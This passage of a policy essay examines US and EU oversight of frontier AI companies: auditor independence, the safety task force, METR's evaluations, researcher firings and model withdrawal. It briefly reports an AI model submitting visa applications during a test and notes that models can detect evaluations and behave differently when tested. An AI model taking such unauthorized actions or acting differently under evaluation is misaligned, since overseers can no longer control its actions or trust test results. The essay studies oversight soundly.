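The Super Intelligence Force has no members whose main job is safety. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official; and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Nothing suggests that Kupor has favored those companies, but Kwak's work on identity and status gives a reason to include members with other backgrounds too.

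The intelligence agencies and the Defense Department are also customers of the AI companies. The Minerals Management Service sold leases to the firms it policed, but it didn't need their product to do its job. A government that relies on AI for defense has a strong reason to protect models from spies and a weaker reason to slow their development.

CAISI has a similar problem. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025, according to Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), the Commerce Department renamed it, shifted its focus towards standards and innovation, and concentrated its evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. The department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology by foreign governments. Other parts of the department promote exports of American AI and decide which exports to forbid. The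 June order commits the government to promoting AI innovation and security together. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would combine evaluation tools with the promotion of industry innovation.

One argument for this arrangement is that companies may share more with a body they don't fear. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The National Transportation Safety Board also learns a great deal without being able to punish anyone, but it can demand evidence after a crash. Mehta points out that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export control bureau has a legal mandate to collect reports of AI incidents or enforce anything about them.

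In October, the task force tried to fill the gap. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No reporting law backs that warning, so its force depends on what else the government could do to a company that ignored it.

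### Who hires the AI auditors

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to dates:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
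- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and is that auditor's client. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 also promised outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology (Fortune, 2023).

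These conditions are close to those in Gujarat before the experiment. Under the accord, auditors have a lot to gain from leniency, since a contract with one of the world's richest companies could be valuable for years. The accord includes no backchecks, no fines for auditors, and no license they could lose. Reputation might still deter some leniency, because an audit firm with many other clients would suffer if it approved controls that then failed in public. But Arthur Andersen faced the same risk and still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

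Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, and wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors are probably right, although established firms would gain from rules that kept cheaper rivals out. Desai's proposals would still let companies choose their own auditors, and changing that was central to the reform in Gujarat.

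METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it has no fees to lose. But it could lose access, because a company that dislikes one report can decline to cooperate with the next. In 2026 two researchers, from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access testing how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. METR published the results in October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

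METR was able to criticize both companies under its own name, which is more than the accord guarantees. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sound, but readers can't check it, and the company being assessed decided what they would see. A government inspector with a duty of secrecy could at least have read the same evidence and acted on it. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks more generally whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

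Mehta proposes a measure of testing that takes both independence and access into account. Each hour of testing counts as

hours × independence × access

where access is 1 for someone who can examine a model's inner workings and 0.2 for someone who can only send it questions. These weights are illustrative. Suppose a fully independent team spends 1,000 hours sending questions, which gives a score of 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 = 200. A company's own staff, with full access but an independence of only 0.2, would score the same for the same hours. On this measure, an auditor who is independent but can see very little adds no more than the company's own staff.

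### Who can be dismissed

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both accounts.

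Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, and staff who work with an outside evaluator could share more than they should. But the three said they feared that what staff heard about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and that could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Boeing's engineers had the same difficulty when they represented the FAA.

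California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about catastrophic risks. It doesn't cover warnings to a private evaluator such as METR. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover warnings about serious dangers even where nobody has broken a law. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* explains the bill's main safeguard, which is that a fired employee would first complain to the Labor Department but could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A hostile department could still rush out a bad decision, but it would have to put its reasons on the record and couldn't bury the case by doing nothing.

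Regulators also need protection. All three leading proposals for an AI regulator would put it in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | Main power or limit |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
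| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies |

Any of them would give the government far more authority than CAISI has. But the Commerce secretary is supposed to help American business, and the president can dismiss the secretary at will. Moving the regulator to an independent commission would separate it from Commerce's promotional work, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* it would probably not protect the commissioners from dismissal.

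None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and this may protect oversight better than a clause about tenure. A president can't fire California's attorney general, and the state can act alone against companies that do business there. But California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for the companies it covers.

A regulator also needs money that neither the industry nor an annoyed politician can take away. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a tax on the AI sector, partly to provide steady revenue for oversight. Fannie Mae's influence over its regulator's budget is a reason to give the tax revenue to the AI regulator without a yearly vote. Legislators should also avoid tying the regulator's budget to the industry's revenue, because the regulator would then have a reason to want the industry to grow.

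### Promises the companies can change

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still legally controlled the business. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal left the board.

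A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, so we can't tell from the episode whether the board would have stopped a dangerous product. But it shows that legal control is of little use without allies. The directors explained almost nothing in public, and many employees expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Carpenter's account of the FDA suggests that any body will run into trouble if it uses great power before it has a reputation with the people it needs.

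In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had the power to challenge the plan, obtained conditions. Under these conditions, a safety committee of the non-profit can halt the release of a model, and directors must consider only the company's mission on safety questions. These terms are firmer than a company policy because the attorneys general can enforce them. However, almost all the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board when the change took effect, so they largely supervise themselves.

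Anthropic gave outsiders part of the control through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. Fortune reported in October 2026, citing the company's filing to go public, that a single share held by the seven co-founders through a company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. This arrangement protects the company from shareholders who want faster profits more than it protects the public from the founders. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees elected their own successors, the kind of self-appointed power that Madison distrusted. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

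Neither OpenAI's governance structure nor Anthropic's stops the company from rewriting its safety policy. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee decides on safeguards, and the board can reverse those decisions. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that stopping would achieve little while competitors continued.

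That argument may be correct, and it shows why such promises are weak. Each company can keep a burdensome promise only if its rivals do too, and none can force the others to. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and rated voluntary commitments the weakest. The ratings are one person's judgment, but the companies' revisions to their own commitments support the same conclusion.

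### Withdrawing a model

A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights, it cannot switch off copies that other people have made. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Releasing weights corresponds to the project that nobody can dismantle in the earlier example of quasi-option value. Publishing weights also has benefits, since outside researchers can study the model without the company's permission and no single company controls who may use it. But a regulator that wants time to learn has to take that time before the release.

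The government can quickly reverse the release of a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). By contrast, the FDA took four years after a failed trial to withdraw the drug Makena. Switching off a model will probably get harder as hospitals, banks and the government come to depend on it, just as drivers came to depend on leaded gasoline. It also wouldn't stop a thief who has already copied the model's weights from using them.

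A government that can withdraw a model can also use that power to punish the model's maker. Asterisk describes how the Defense Department retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, in part by trying to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The department argued that it should be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose, and that a contractor shouldn't set its limits. Whichever side was right about weapons, the dispute shows that an administration may have reasons besides safety to hurt an AI company.

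The public would find it easier to tell a safety decision from a punishment if the government published its rules. The June executive order disclaims any requirement for a license, and as of November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework it uses to review models. A coalition had asked for the framework's release in September in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. The government can publish the standard for withdrawing a model, the length of a withdrawal and the company's right to appeal, though some details of how officials test for dangerous abilities should stay secret. Judges can reject a badly explained decision, as they did in the airbag case, but they have little basis for reviewing a decision made without a published standard.

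A president can also easily reverse oversight that rests on executive orders. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI in January 2025. When Trump signed his own in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reported. For 17 months the government had less information about a fast-changing industry than it later decided it needed. The Asterisk commentary proposes putting more oversight capacity in Congress and the states, for instance by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical experts from 1972 until 1995. It acknowledges that spreading out authority this way would also slow down a president with good policies.

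### The European alternative

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause widespread harm. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the company doesn't choose the inspector.

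The law also gives the Commission some insulation from national governments. EU treaties forbid its members to take instructions from any government, and no single head of government can dismiss them. The AI Office does no better than CAISI on mission, because the Commission wants to expand Europe's AI industry and is helping to pay for computing centers to do so. Birhane and colleagues cite complaints that the act's code of practice, written with industry participation, became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. They also accuse the Commission of uncritically adopting the industry's call to "simplify" the act before it was fully in force.

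The Commission has had the powers to fine and withdraw for only about four months, so it's too early to say how it will use them. Mehta points out that the act also mostly leaves out systems a company uses internally and never intends to sell, although these are often its most capable ones. This gap matters more as companies use AI to build AI.

### What is different about AI

Speed is the most obvious difference. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it, but Mehta thinks safeguards need to respond within weeks or a few quarters. Under Mehta's plan, safeguards would tighten automatically as models became more capable, autonomous and widely connected, much as a bank must hold more capital against riskier loans. This would avoid a new argument over each model. But an AI regulator that relied on the companies' own measurements would repeat the SEC's mistake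 with the investment banks.

Expertise is also unusually concentrated. A few companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models, and they own the computers needed to study them. In McCarty's model, these conditions favor the firms even when regulators are honest. Bank regulators struggled with the banks' mathematics, but universities taught it and outsiders could check it by hand. Hiring from the AI companies is the quickest way to gain expertise, but it brings in people whose friends and former colleagues still work there.

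Rost notes that recent AI models detect evaluations and change their behavior, so even full access may not reveal how a model behaves in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar until 2015, when regulators exposed software that cut emissions only during official tests. Engineers had written that software, and investigators could find it. But an AI model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to, so the company may be as unaware of it as the inspector, and independent auditors can't solve the problem through honesty alone.

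Most of the other weaknesses have little to do with the technology. The companies choose their auditors because the accord lets them, and Congress could give that choice to someone else. It could also put a regulator outside the department that promotes exports, fund that regulator through a fixed charge, and protect employees who talk to outside evaluators. A shortage of qualified people would limit the pool of auditors, but Gujarat assigned auditors to hundreds of factories, and the accord covers six companies.
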